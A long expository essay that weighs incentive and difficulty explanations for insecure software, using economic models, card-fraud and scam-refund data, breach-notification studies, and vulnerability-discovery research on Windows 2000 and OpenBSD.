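# Is software insecure because of bad incentives or because security is hard? The evidence, and the same question about AI alignment

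## Two explanations of insecure software and what each predicts

Software security means keeping programs from doing what their owners have forbidden, such as giving out private records, moving money, or stopping on a stranger's command. Programmers have worked on it since people first shared computers, yet attackers still break into systems every day, and researchers give two explanations. The incentive explanation is that insecurity persists mainly because those able to prevent failures do not bear the consequences. The difficulty explanation is that it persists mainly because secure software is very hard to build, even for those who want it. A government that believes the incentive explanation will want to make software companies pay for the damage. One that believes the difficulty explanation will expect such a law to punish companies for faults they had no way to find, and may prefer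 to fund research.

The dispute is mostly about vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone break a system's security rules. Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 64 characters and never checks how long the name is. A longer name overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction the computer will run. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. Here it would be a name whose extra characters send the computer to the attacker's own instructions. The maintainers fix the flaw with a patch, a revised version of the program that checks the length, but each machine stays open to attack until its owner installs it. A vulnerability that the maintainers don't know about has no patch and is called a zero-day. Someone has to pay for careful work at every step, from writing the check to installing the patch, and that work may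 also be harder than it looks.

### The incentive explanation

The economic argument took shape in 2001, when Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* used basic microeconomics to explain security failures that the field had mostly treated as technical. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had noticed that banks liable for disputed cash machine withdrawals suffered less fraud than banks that could leave the loss with their customers, and he looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

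One problem Anderson found was an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. He took his example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The owner of one such computer might happily spend $100 to protect it, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft, because the damage would fall on those companies.

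Customers could correct some of this by paying more for secure products, if they could recognise them. Anderson borrowed the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to show what happens when they can't. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 "lemons" worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. A software company that spends a year making its product more secure is like the owner of a good car, because customers can't see the extra quality and so won't pay for it.

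Software companies also have an incentive to ship early. A software product gains value with every additional user, the first copy costs millions and the rest almost nothing, and customers find it expensive to switch to a rival. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company gains much more by arriving early than by arriving late with better security. Anderson thought the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in many such markets. A company with a new platform also has to win over the developers who write applications for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson observed that the access controls in Windows NT were often irrelevant because most applications ran with an administrator's full powers.

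Anderson drew a more modest conclusion than his examples might suggest, that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to missing technical measures. That leaves plenty of room for difficulty as a cause. In one of the paper's calculations, a lone attacker beats a far better-funded defender because a large program has so many bugs. Five years later, Anderson and Moore kept the "at least" wording in *The Economics of Information Security* and added a stronger claim, that most commercial software contains flaws its makers could easily have prevented. They presented this as common experience and did not measure it.

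The security writer Bruce Schneier went much further in *Information Security and Externalities* in 2007, writing that information security "is not a technological problem. It is an economics problem." He argued that vendors weigh extra developers, fewer features and a later release against the cost of patches, some bad press and perhaps some lost sales, but leave out what their customers spend on protective products, consultants and cleaning up. Schneier predicted that companies would come up with the right technology if vendors were made liable, and that otherwise vendors would not bother with security technology however well it worked. He gives no evidence that the right technology would appear. His prediction assumes that such technology can be found at a price a company would pay, which the difficulty explanation denies.

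Schneier has not always put it so strongly. After an attack through household devices knocked websites offline, Schneier (2016) testified that the episode was "as much a failure of market and policy as it was of technology". *On Software Liabilities* (Schneier 2024) grants that software is complicated but supports liability anyway, because courts have handled complicated cases in other industries. Jen Easterly, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, told a hacker conference in August 2024 that vendors had been able to sell defective products for decades because the incentives were "speed to market and features, not security", according to IT Brew's *Relying on market forces won't solve cybersecurity crises* (2024).

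### The difficulty explanation

The opposing explanation, that security is hard, is older. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* described security as "a negative kind of requirement". Running an airline's program is enough to show that it can print a passenger list, but showing that nobody can get the list without permission requires thinking of every possible way to try. Everyday use exposes ordinary bugs, because people complain about them, but it rarely exposes security flaws, because users who follow the rules never try the forbidden path. A security flaw can therefore go unnoticed for years.

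Saltzer and Schroeder also had evidence from tests. Testers had tried to break into many different general-purpose systems, and every time, they showed that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to see. Flaws turned up even in systems whose designers had made security an important aim, and no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of large systems. Those designers wanted security, so their failures bear directly on the dispute, but they don't settle it. Security was only one of the designers' aims, and nobody had checked whether they would have faced consequences for failing.

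Matt Blaze (2016), a computer scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, told Congress that computer science "does not yet know how to build" large, complex software that behaves correctly every time. His reason was that each new component may affect any of the others in ways nobody intended. Ten components make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of components more than quadruples the number of pairs that could interact in unintended ways, even before counting interactions among three or more. Blaze said defects typically increase far faster than the amount of code. Encryption and simplicity both help, but even small, carefully written programs can hide flaws, so developers still have to keep searching for them and fix them before attackers find them.

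Blaze was arguing against a proposal to give the police access to encrypted systems. The difficulty of making software secure was a main premise, so Blaze had reason to state it forcefully. The testimony also discussed incentives. Blaze expected developers short of time and money to do the minimum on an access feature that their users had no use for.

*Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, gives both explanations. It finds no comprehensive science of how to combine components safely, although a typical web application may contain hundreds of them. The committee writes that even the best-intentioned supplier often cannot feasibly guarantee that a system is free of important kinds of defect. In the same chapter, it blames a market in which suppliers are seldom liable for the shoddiest products. It also notes that many of the problems on similar lists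 from 1995 and 2005 remain unsolved. We would expect that if the problems are hard, but also if nobody had much reason to pay for solutions.

### A model that separates the two

Hardly anyone on either side thinks that only one of these things matters, so asking for *the* cause gets nowhere. It is more useful to ask how much insecurity would be left if the people able to prevent it bore its whole cost. A small model makes that question precise. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security, and let z be what it spends, in millions of dollars. In the simplest version of one of their formulas, the probability of a breach is

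S(z) = v/(az + 1).

The number a measures how much security the money buys. With a = 10, the first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, while with a = 1 that takes $1 million. The difficulty explanation amounts to the claim that a is low.

If a breach costs L million, the defender wants to minimize S(z) × L + z, the expected loss plus the spending. It should keep spending until one more dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. This happens when az + 1 = √(avL), which brings the probability of a breach down to √(v/(aL)). If avL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the defender should spend nothing.

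Gordon and Loeb counted only the firm's own loss. To include the externality, we can use two values of L, $1 million for the firm's loss in a breach and $10 million for everyone's combined loss, including the firm's. We set v to 0.6. These numbers are only for illustration.

| How much security money buys | Firm's own best spending | Breach probability | Socially best spending | Breach probability | Part that incentives explain |
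|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10 | $145,000 | 0.245 | $675,000 | 0.077 | 0.167 |
| a = 1 | nothing | 0.600 | $1.45 million | 0.245 | 0.355 |
| a = 0.1 | nothing | 0.600 | nothing | 0.600 | 0 |

With a = 10, a firm that considers only its own losses leaves a breach probability of about 0.245. If it had to count everyone's losses, it would spend more than four times as much, and the probability would drop to about 0.077. Incentives explain the difference between those two probabilities. The 0.077 is residual risk, the risk that remains when a defender spends as much on security as would be best for society. With a = 1, the firm spends nothing and the probability stays at 0.6. Socially best spending would cut it by more than half, but would still leave it at 0.245.

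Attackers therefore get in at the same rate, 0.245, whether a selfish defender faces a manageable problem or a defender who does everything society could ask faces one ten times harder. An outsider who sees only that rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

Low spending is no better as a clue, because a harder problem can look like neglect. If a falls from 10 to 1, the firm's budget falls from $145,000 to zero, though the law, the possible losses and the firm's attitude have not changed. Security spending just buys less protection. The best amount for society is now higher than before, at $1.45 million, and an investigator who compared that with the firm's zero would probably conclude that the firm was negligent. Better incentives would close the gap, but it is so wide because the problem is hard. At a = 0.1, spending is not worthwhile even for society, and all the risk is residual. With these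 values of v and L, incentives explain most when a is around 1.7, a problem of middling difficulty, and less when the problem is easier or harder.

The model covers a single period, so it leaves out the reward for shipping first, except as one more cost that a vendor might add to z. Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant, whereas real attackers choose their targets. They did not intend the model for catastrophic losses or national assets. They also assume that enough money can push the probability of a breach arbitrarily close to zero. In a footnote they consider a variant in which some of the risk does not respond to spending, and a firm believer in the difficulty explanation would start from there.

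### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can look up the value of *a* for a real program, so the useful evidence comes from cases where one factor changed, or was unusual from the start, while the others stayed roughly the same.

The two explanations predict different results from a law that moves losses onto the party able to prevent them. If the incentive explanation is right, that party should spend more on security, and breaches should fall within a few years through methods that already existed. If difficulty is the main trouble, spending may also rise, but breaches should fall much less. The money should go into whatever protects that party, such as insurance, contracts and compliance paperwork, and some companies should withdraw products they cannot make safe. A bigger security budget after the law changes is therefore weak evidence for the incentive explanation. To support it, total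 losses have to fall, not just move to someone with weaker legal representation.

Some defenders need no such law, because they already bear most of their own losses and have plenty of money. If bad incentives explain insecure software, attackers should rarely break into these defenders' systems, and regular break-ins would suggest that security is hard. But rich targets attract more attempts and better attackers, so a long list of breaches does not by itself mean that each attempt had a good chance of success. Careful defenders also run software that other people wrote. Anderson and Moore compare some kinds of security to a medieval city where each family guards its own stretch of wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. If the attackers got in through a supplier's careless code, the break-in may be evidence about the supplier's incentives, however hard the victim tried.

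A better method of building software or finding its flaws raises a. In the example, raising a from 1 to 10 cuts the firm's breach probability from 0.6 to 0.245 with no change in the law, and security becomes worth buying where it was not before. So if difficulty was the obstacle, a good new method should spread with little outside pressure, and breaches should fall where it is adopted. Schneier's strong version implies that vendors won't adopt the method until somebody makes them pay. But vendors may also hold back because adopting it means rewriting old code and retraining programmers. In that case the method has not raised a much in practice, however well it works in a laboratory, and its slow uptake is evidence of difficulty.

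### When incentives make the problem harder

All of this treats a as a fact of nature, but it may partly result from what companies choose to build. Anderson wrote in 2001 that one way to take away the attacker's advantage is to make the security-critical part of a system so small that testers can find its bugs, which specialists had understood by the early 1970s. He doubted that platform vendors would do it soon, because a small core makes applications harder to develop and vendors need to please developers. If he was right, the security-critical part is too large to test adequately partly because of a commercial decision. Blaze's argument about interactions supports the same conclusion, since the features that sell a product also multiply the interactions.

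Better tools may then do little to reduce breaches. In a longer survey, also called *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore wrote that perhaps 30% of large software projects fail, and that this figure had not seemed to change as tools and training improved, because people used the improvements to attempt bigger projects. They offered this as an analogy for security and had no data showing that security works the same way. If it does, companies will use better tools to build larger and more complicated systems, and breaches will stay about as common as before.

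The difficulty of securing software also weakens the incentive to do it. Akerlof's car sellers know which cars are lemons, but Anderson and Moore point out that a software vendor may not know how secure its own product is. The National Academies describe the result as a "catch 22" in which poor tools and practices leave suppliers unable to warrant their products, and suppliers who cannot warrant their products have less reason to invest in better tools. Buyers cannot reward security because nobody can measure it. Both explanations are then true, and a reformer could start with either the tools or the incentives.

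If this third possibility is right, a case has to run for longer before it counts as evidence. A change in liability might do little in the first few years, while companies still rely on their existing large systems, but much more over ten or twenty years, as they replace those systems with simpler ones and pay for better tools. A disappointing result after two years would therefore fit this possibility as well as it fits the difficulty explanation. The evidence for difficulty would be much stronger if attackers still broke into a defender that had money, decades of strong motivation and the freedom to keep its systems simple.

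## Bank card fraud and breach notices: laws that moved the cost

Card companies and regulators have changed who pays when a criminal takes money from a bank account several times, often when better protection was already on sale. The question in each case is whether total losses fell or only moved to someone else or to a kind of fraud the new rule didn't cover.

### Cash machines

The comparison that set Anderson thinking was between countries that placed the burden of proof differently when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and stayed that way until they faced epidemics of fraud. American banks had less fraud and also spent less on security.

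The lower spending is odd, because in Gordon and Loeb's model a firm that bears more of the loss spends more. Anderson argues that the American banks spent their money more effectively. Anderson and Moore suggest in *Information Security Economics* that British banks got so little for their money because their staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, and so became lazy. If so, liability raised *a*, the amount of security that each dollar buys. Presumably a bank that has to refund disputed withdrawals also learns from them where its system is failing.

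Some of the European spending may have been a reaction to the epidemics, and four countries are a small sample. Still, the difficulty of security can't easily explain the pattern, because cash machines posed much the same technical problem everywhere.

### Chip cards in the United States

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working card. A chip generates a new code for each transaction, which makes a copy nearly useless. Many countries moved to chips in the 2000s, often because their governments pushed for it. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) describes how US card networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, made the change later, through their own rules. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal bore the loss from in-person fraud on a chip card. Before that, the bank that issued the card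 bore it. The issuer still paid if both sides had adopted chips or if neither had, so each side had a reason not to adopt last.

Chip payments rose from 3% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 27% in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Over that year, in-person fraud fell from 12.17 to 9.34 cents per $100 spent, while remote fraud, such as using a stolen card number online, rose from 15.45 to 18.71 cents. The Federal Reserve (2018) found that the total fraud rate barely changed. On these figures, the new rule mostly moved fraud to the internet.

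Data from a longer period make that less certain. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, looked only at debit cards and found no surge in remote fraud straight after the change, just a gradual rise over a decade. But remote fraud did rise sharply in Britain, France and Australia after they adopted chips, according to work by Doug King of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, described in the trade publication Digital Transactions. Losses in those countries later eased, and King expected American losses to do the same in time.

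Counterfeit card fraud, which chips were meant to stop, fits the incentive explanation less well. Hayashi calculated counterfeit debit card fraud separately for networks such as Visa and Mastercard and for those that grew out of cash machine networks, which usually use a PIN. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi 2026) added figures for 2023.

| Counterfeit debit card fraud, cents per $100 spent in person | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
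|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Mastercard type | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Cash machine type | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

On the larger networks, the fall lasted only a few years. Hayashi attributes this partly to criminals making copies with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The issuer generally pays for that kind of fraud, so a shop with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse the stripe. These networks also asked for a signature where many other countries required a PIN, and they dropped the signature requirement in 2018. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on these networks tripled, from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023.

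Counterfeiting was not too hard to stop. In France and Australia it cost about 0.1 cents per $100 in 2021. The American networks chose to keep the stripe working and to do without PINs, but Hayashi's accounts list only issuers, shops and cardholders as bearing the losses. The rule had moved the loss more than it had reduced it. By 2021, shops on the larger networks were losing 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person spending and issuers were losing 4.3. Cardholders were losing 2.5 cents, more than before, although the rules on what they owe had not changed.

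Britain has had chips for longer, and its figures are better. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that counterfeit card losses fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and it credits chips with the decline. Remote card fraud losses hardly changed, going from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. Because people were spending more on their cards, total card fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent. That is a real reduction in the rate of harm, although remote fraud now makes up most of the remaining losses.

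### Refunds for British scam victims

Chips don't protect customers who are tricked into making a payment themselves. For example, a house buyer may get an email that appears to come from their solicitor but gives a criminal's account details for the deposit. In Britain this is called authorised push payment fraud. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code on refunds, and in 2023 they returned 68% of what their customers lost this way, while other firms returned 17%. The bank that held the criminal's account generally paid nothing.

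In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory. The victim's bank must normally repay up to £85,000 within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half. Banks may deduct £100 and may refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless they are vulnerable. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports in its latest figures, from 30 July 2026, that banks refunded £316 million over the first 18 months, or 88% of the money lost in claims that the rule covers. Banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. The refunds moved money from banks to victims, and would have done so even if the banks had prevented no fraud.

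The regulator commissioned Frontier Economics to find out whether fraud had fallen too. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that losses over Britain's main bank transfer system were about 21%, or £73 million, below their 2023 level in the first year. Every bank came under the rule at once, so the consultants had no unaffected group for comparison. Their best evidence is that the worst firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut.

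The incentive explanation predicts that pattern, but part of it would probably have appeared anyway, since firms with the worst figures in one period have often just had a bad run. In the interviews, firms outside the old code said that having to pay had largely driven their new checks. One firm inside the code was already running another big programme, and said that without the rule it would not have made major changes at the same time to tackle the accounts criminals use to collect money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* credits the policy with the fall, while the consultants say only that the rule was at least partly responsible.

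Some of the fraud probably went elsewhere. After several stable years, losses on payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rule, and the £73 million calculation includes many of them.

The rule also cost banks £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted the whole £39 million increase in fraud abroad, which gives a range from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. So even if the rule caused all the growth in fraud abroad, fraud overall fell by about £52 million, but preventing it cost about as much. The consultants expect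 the true benefit to be larger, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

UK Finance reports that losses to this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Its figures include business and international payments, and it dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim paid. Investment scams can take well over a year to come to light, so many of the scams counted in 2025 began before the rule. But the £73 million estimate leaves out any scam that took more than six months to report, and UK Finance (2026) objected that this misses much of the investment and romance fraud, which is growing fast. Both complaints are fair, so it will take longer to find out how much the rule slowed scams, if at all.

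UK Finance's breakdown by type of scam is more direct evidence of how hard fraud is to prevent. When a criminal replaces a solicitor's account details with different ones, the bank can often catch it by checking the name on the receiving account. Losses from fake invoices and similar scams fell to £41.3 million, the lowest since 2020. But someone investing in a fictitious fund is paying the account they mean to pay, so the check doesn't catch the scam. Investment scam losses rose 40%, to £221.5 million.

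The same banks handled both kinds of payment but did much better where they had a check that worked. The comparison is imperfect because scams that redirect payments had been declining before the rule, and many of the investment scams predate it. Still, the result is consistent with liability working mainly by getting firms to use methods they already have.

### Breach notices

In October 2023, the British regulator also began publishing how much scam fraud each large bank had and how much each refunded. Frontier Economics found that banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but it saw no clear sign that customers left the worst performers or that publication led to much investment.

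Breach notification laws also rely heavily on publicity. Every US state now has a law requiring companies that lose personal data to tell the people affected. Schneier's economic argument for these laws, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, is that a company that has to announce its breaches bears more of their true cost, so it will spend more to prevent them.

States passed these laws at different times, so their effects could be estimated by comparing states. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared the change in identity theft complaints in a state after its law took effect with the change in states that had no law yet. The complaints were those made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The estimated effect of a law was an average fall in complaints of about 6%, relative to states without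 one. An effect of that size is possible even if complaints rise everywhere, for example by 3% in a state with a new law and by 10% in states without one.

This estimate is fragile. Schneier reported that an earlier version of the study, with data from 2002 to 2007, put the fall at only about 2%. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the researchers as concluding at the time that they had found no statistically significant effect, meaning that chance could easily explain the difference.

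Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft. Someone who receives a notice may check their accounts and report a theft they would otherwise have missed, so a law could increase complaints while reducing theft. A national retailer that improves its security because of one state's law also protects customers in states without a law, so comparing states misses some of the benefit. If thieves turned to victims in states without a law, the comparison would overstate the benefit. Even a real fall in theft might come from customers closing their accounts in time rather than from better security.

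*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still calls the question "far from settled". Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a study that treats the laws as several different policies, because some also require companies to tell a regulator, some let victims sue, and some excuse breaches that are unlikely to do harm. A single average across all the laws could hide some that work and others that don't. The study compares each state that has a law with a weighted mix of other states with a similar earlier record.

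### Why payments are a favourable case

Rules that made companies pay for fraud had clearer effects than rules that only made them disclose breaches, but payments are unusually well suited to rules of the first kind. A bank knows exactly how much a fraud cost and can compare that with the price of preventing it. Stolen medical records have no such price, and patients may never learn which company lost them. A bank can also act alone to prevent some fraud, by holding a suspicious payment or closing an account. But UK Finance says that 66% of authorised payment fraud cases start online, and it wants technology companies to share the cost. Banks would gain from that, but they are right that they can't take down a fraudulent advertisement.

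Banks can also cut their losses without keeping criminals out. British banks recorded 1.8 million cases of card fraud in 2016 and 3.8 million in 2025, yet the total loss fell slightly, from £618.1 million to £594.9 million, because the average loss per case was much smaller. A bank can count that as a success, but a hospital whose records are stolen twice as often can't, because stolen records can't be made secret again.

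Software vendors would find liability harder to manage than banks do. A bank can predict and budget for card fraud because it consists of millions of small losses. Anderson and Moore point out that attackers often exploit a vulnerability in one program that many firms use, so the losses can arrive all at once. An insurer that covered such a program might face claims from all its customers in the same week. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made vendors responsible for these risks.

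The payment results should therefore apply best to flaws that vendors already know how to prevent, such as a program that never checks the length of a name. If a vendor leaves those in because fixing them costs money, making it pay for the damage should help, much as having to give refunds pushed careless banks to adopt ordinary checks. The European Union's new product liability rules may do this. Flaws that nobody knows how to find are most like investment scams, where banks had good reason to stop the payments but often couldn't reliably tell which ones were fraudulent.

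## Windows 2000 and OpenBSD: how many flaws a large program holds

Even a vendor that has to pay for its flaws can only remove the ones it finds. The strongest case for the difficulty explanation is that a large program has far too many flaws for anyone to find them all. Researchers have argued for this using arithmetic and theorems about computation, and a few have checked it against the records of real programs.

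### Faults and size

Programmers often measure faults by defect density, the number of faults per thousand lines of code. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* cites an estimate of three to six for well-written code. At that density, the roughly 35 million lines of Windows 2000 would have contained 105,000 to 210,000 faults. Anderson assumed a million, or about 29 per thousand lines. Most faults, such as a misplaced button, don't matter for security. In OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first, Ozment and Schechter counted one reported vulnerability for roughly every 150,000 lines.

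The number of faults in the way a program's parts work together can grow faster than the program's length. Defect density misses this, because it implies that a program twice as long has twice as many faults. One reason for the faster growth is the number of pairs, which Blaze counted, and another is the number of combinations of settings. A program with ten on/off settings can run in 1,024 ways, and one with twenty can run in more than a million. Each further setting doubles the number, though it may take only a few lines to add. Testers can't try every combination, so they may miss a flaw that appears in only one.

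A program can also be unsafe when each of its parts is protected. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes an attack on programs that mix the languages C and Rust. The C part has a safeguard that stops attackers from diverting the program to other instructions, and Rust's rules prevent memory corruption. The attack corrupts memory through the C part and diverts the program in the Rust part, so neither protection stops it.

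The evidence that the number of flaws grows faster than the amount of code is weaker than the argument for it. Ozment and Schechter compared eight OpenBSD versions and found that those with more new or altered code tended to have more new vulnerabilities, but with so few versions, the link could easily have been chance. The version with the highest density of vulnerabilities had added encryption software, which may have attracted more people looking for flaws.

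### Anderson's million bugs

In 2001 Anderson used the number of bugs in large programs to argue that attack is easier than defence. He supposed that Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs and that a tester needs 1,000,000,000 hours, on average, to find any particular one. In his example, an attacker from the Irish Republican Army wants a list of informers from a British Army computer and has 1,000 hours a year for testing. The army's defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

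When a program has a million bugs, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours, so the attacker finds about one a year. The defender finds about 10,000 of the million, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is 1%. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high for the rates he had just given. The correct figures strengthen his point, because the defender is worse off than he wrote.

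The chance of finding a particular bug within t hours of testing is 1 − e^(−t/1,000,000,000). After ten years, the defender therefore has only about a 9.5% chance of having found the attacker's bug, although Anderson wrote that the defender will have found it by then. The attacker has about ten bugs by that point, and the chance that the defender knows all of them is less than one in ten billion. The defender would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding one particular bug.

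Anderson gave three ways a defender might escape. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, which leaves 10,000. Second, one change might remove many bugs at once. If half of them are overflows, like the name too long for its space, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program the machine can run) might remove all of those. Third, designers could make the security-critical part small enough for testers to find its bugs, though he thought vendors had commercial reasons not to. The table applies his rates to programs with fewer usable bugs.

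| Bugs the attacker can use | Time a lone attacker needs to find one | Chance that the defender has found it by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 1% |
| 500,000 | 2 years | 2% |
| 10,000 | 100 years | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | over 99.9% |

Removing half the bugs barely helps. If only 10,000 bugs are usable, a lone attacker would need a century to find one, but Anderson expected the attacker to recruit 100 volunteers or trade bugs with other groups. A hundred attackers would find a usable bug within a year while doing only a hundredth of the defender's work, and the defender would again have only a 1% chance of knowing about it. With only 1,000 usable bugs, they would find one in about ten years, and the defender's chance would still be less than 10%. The defender starts to win only when the number is down to a hundred or so, and testing is far too slow a way to get there. Making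 the critical part of the program much smaller might reduce the number enough, as might tools that remove nearly every kind of bug.

The calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. But some flaws are obvious and many testers use the same tools, so attackers and defenders will often find the same ones. This overlap makes each fix more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. The calculation also assumes that the defender reports every bug and the vendor fixes it. Anderson doubted both. He joked that Microsoft would start ignoring a defender who sent it so many reports. He also wrote that an American intelligence agency could report a Windows flaw and protect 250 million Americans, or keep quiet and use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency would get credit for successful spying, while its superiors would probably never hear of the attacks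 it had failed to prevent.

### Whether the flaws run out

Anderson's numbers were invented, but records of real flaws allow a rough check. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a public database that listed 134 vulnerabilities in Windows 2000 by May 2003, just over three years after its release. If 1% of a million bugs affect security, the defender in Anderson's example would find about 100 vulnerabilities a year, or a little over 300 in the same period. The real count is of a similar size. But it could also be 134 if Windows 2000 had only 150 vulnerabilities to begin with and testers had found nearly all of them. To tell how many are left, researchers look at whether discoveries slow down.

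The security writer Dan Geer framed this as a question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. He credited the question to Schneier in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), a speech to the Black Hat security conference. According to a text of the passage on the Dailydave mailing list, removing one vulnerability from a program with six is a real improvement, but removing one from a program with six thousand has "no detectable value". If vulnerabilities are sparse, a vendor that had to pay for break-ins could make its product safe by finding and fixing them, but if they are dense, the money is better spent on limiting the damage.

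Geer thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the whole market in them. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes that view alongside Schneier's view that they are plentiful but uneven, so removing the many easy ones greatly improves security. A reader commenting on Schneier's *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?* (2015) pointed out that whether patching is worthwhile doesn't depend only on the number of vulnerabilities. Patching helps even when vulnerabilities are dense if attackers and defenders look in the same places, but it may not help even when they are sparse if the two groups look in different places.

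Rescorla counted the vulnerabilities reported in each quarter after the release of four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) and found no clear decline in any of them. He also grouped vulnerabilities from many programs by the year they entered the code. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Reports of severe vulnerabilities declined no faster than reports of the rest.

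Pooling all the data did produce a decline, but the pooled data exaggerate it, because recent programs can't yet have old flaws. Even so, the fitted curve implies that it takes about 2.8 years to find half of the vulnerabilities. (Rescorla gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.)

Rescorla claimed only that his data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. He had just 39 vulnerabilities for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat Linux, so he could easily have missed a moderate fall in the rate.

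Even so, Rescorla argued that publishing a flaw, even with a patch, helps attackers break into the machines of people who are slow to install it. Keeping quiet is worse only if an attacker is likely to find the flaw anyway. Suppose the attacks after publication would cost $1 million, and an attacker who found the flaw first would do another $500,000 of damage in secret. Publishing then reduces the expected loss only if the chance that an attacker will find the flaw exceeds two in three. When a program has very many flaws, the chance that an attacker will find the same one is tiny, so Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching faster and recovering from attacks.

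Ozment and Schechter thought the problem was the database, which did not reliably record when a flaw had entered the code. OpenBSD's developers keep a public record of every change, so the two researchers could trace each of 140 vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. They also chose OpenBSD as a favourable case, because its developers cared a lot about security. If flaws were not running out there, they were presumably not running out in systems whose developers cared less.

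The study covers 15 releases over 7.5 years, from May 1998 to November 2005. The first release already contained 87 of the 140 vulnerabilities. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models. Only one fitted the data, and its estimate was that people had found 67.6% of the older flaws, which would leave about 40. Progress was slow, since the median lifetime of the older flaws was at least 2.6 years, and is longer if many of them remain.

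In Anderson's example, the defender finds about 7% of the bugs in 7.5 years, and the rate of bug reports falls too slowly for anyone to notice. The number of older flaws left in OpenBSD fell much faster. OpenBSD's developers wanted security, and their old code seems to have become safer.

But reports also depend on how many people are looking, which Ozment and Schechter could not measure. Some of the decline may be due to people losing interest in old code. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), which Blaze worked on, examined a decade of vulnerabilities and found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and at the web server project Tomcat, the number of people contributing fixes changed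 in proportion to the number of fixes. A sudden large increase in searching would be a better test. Firefox had one in 2026, and Mozilla took the results as a sign that the browser's defects are finite.

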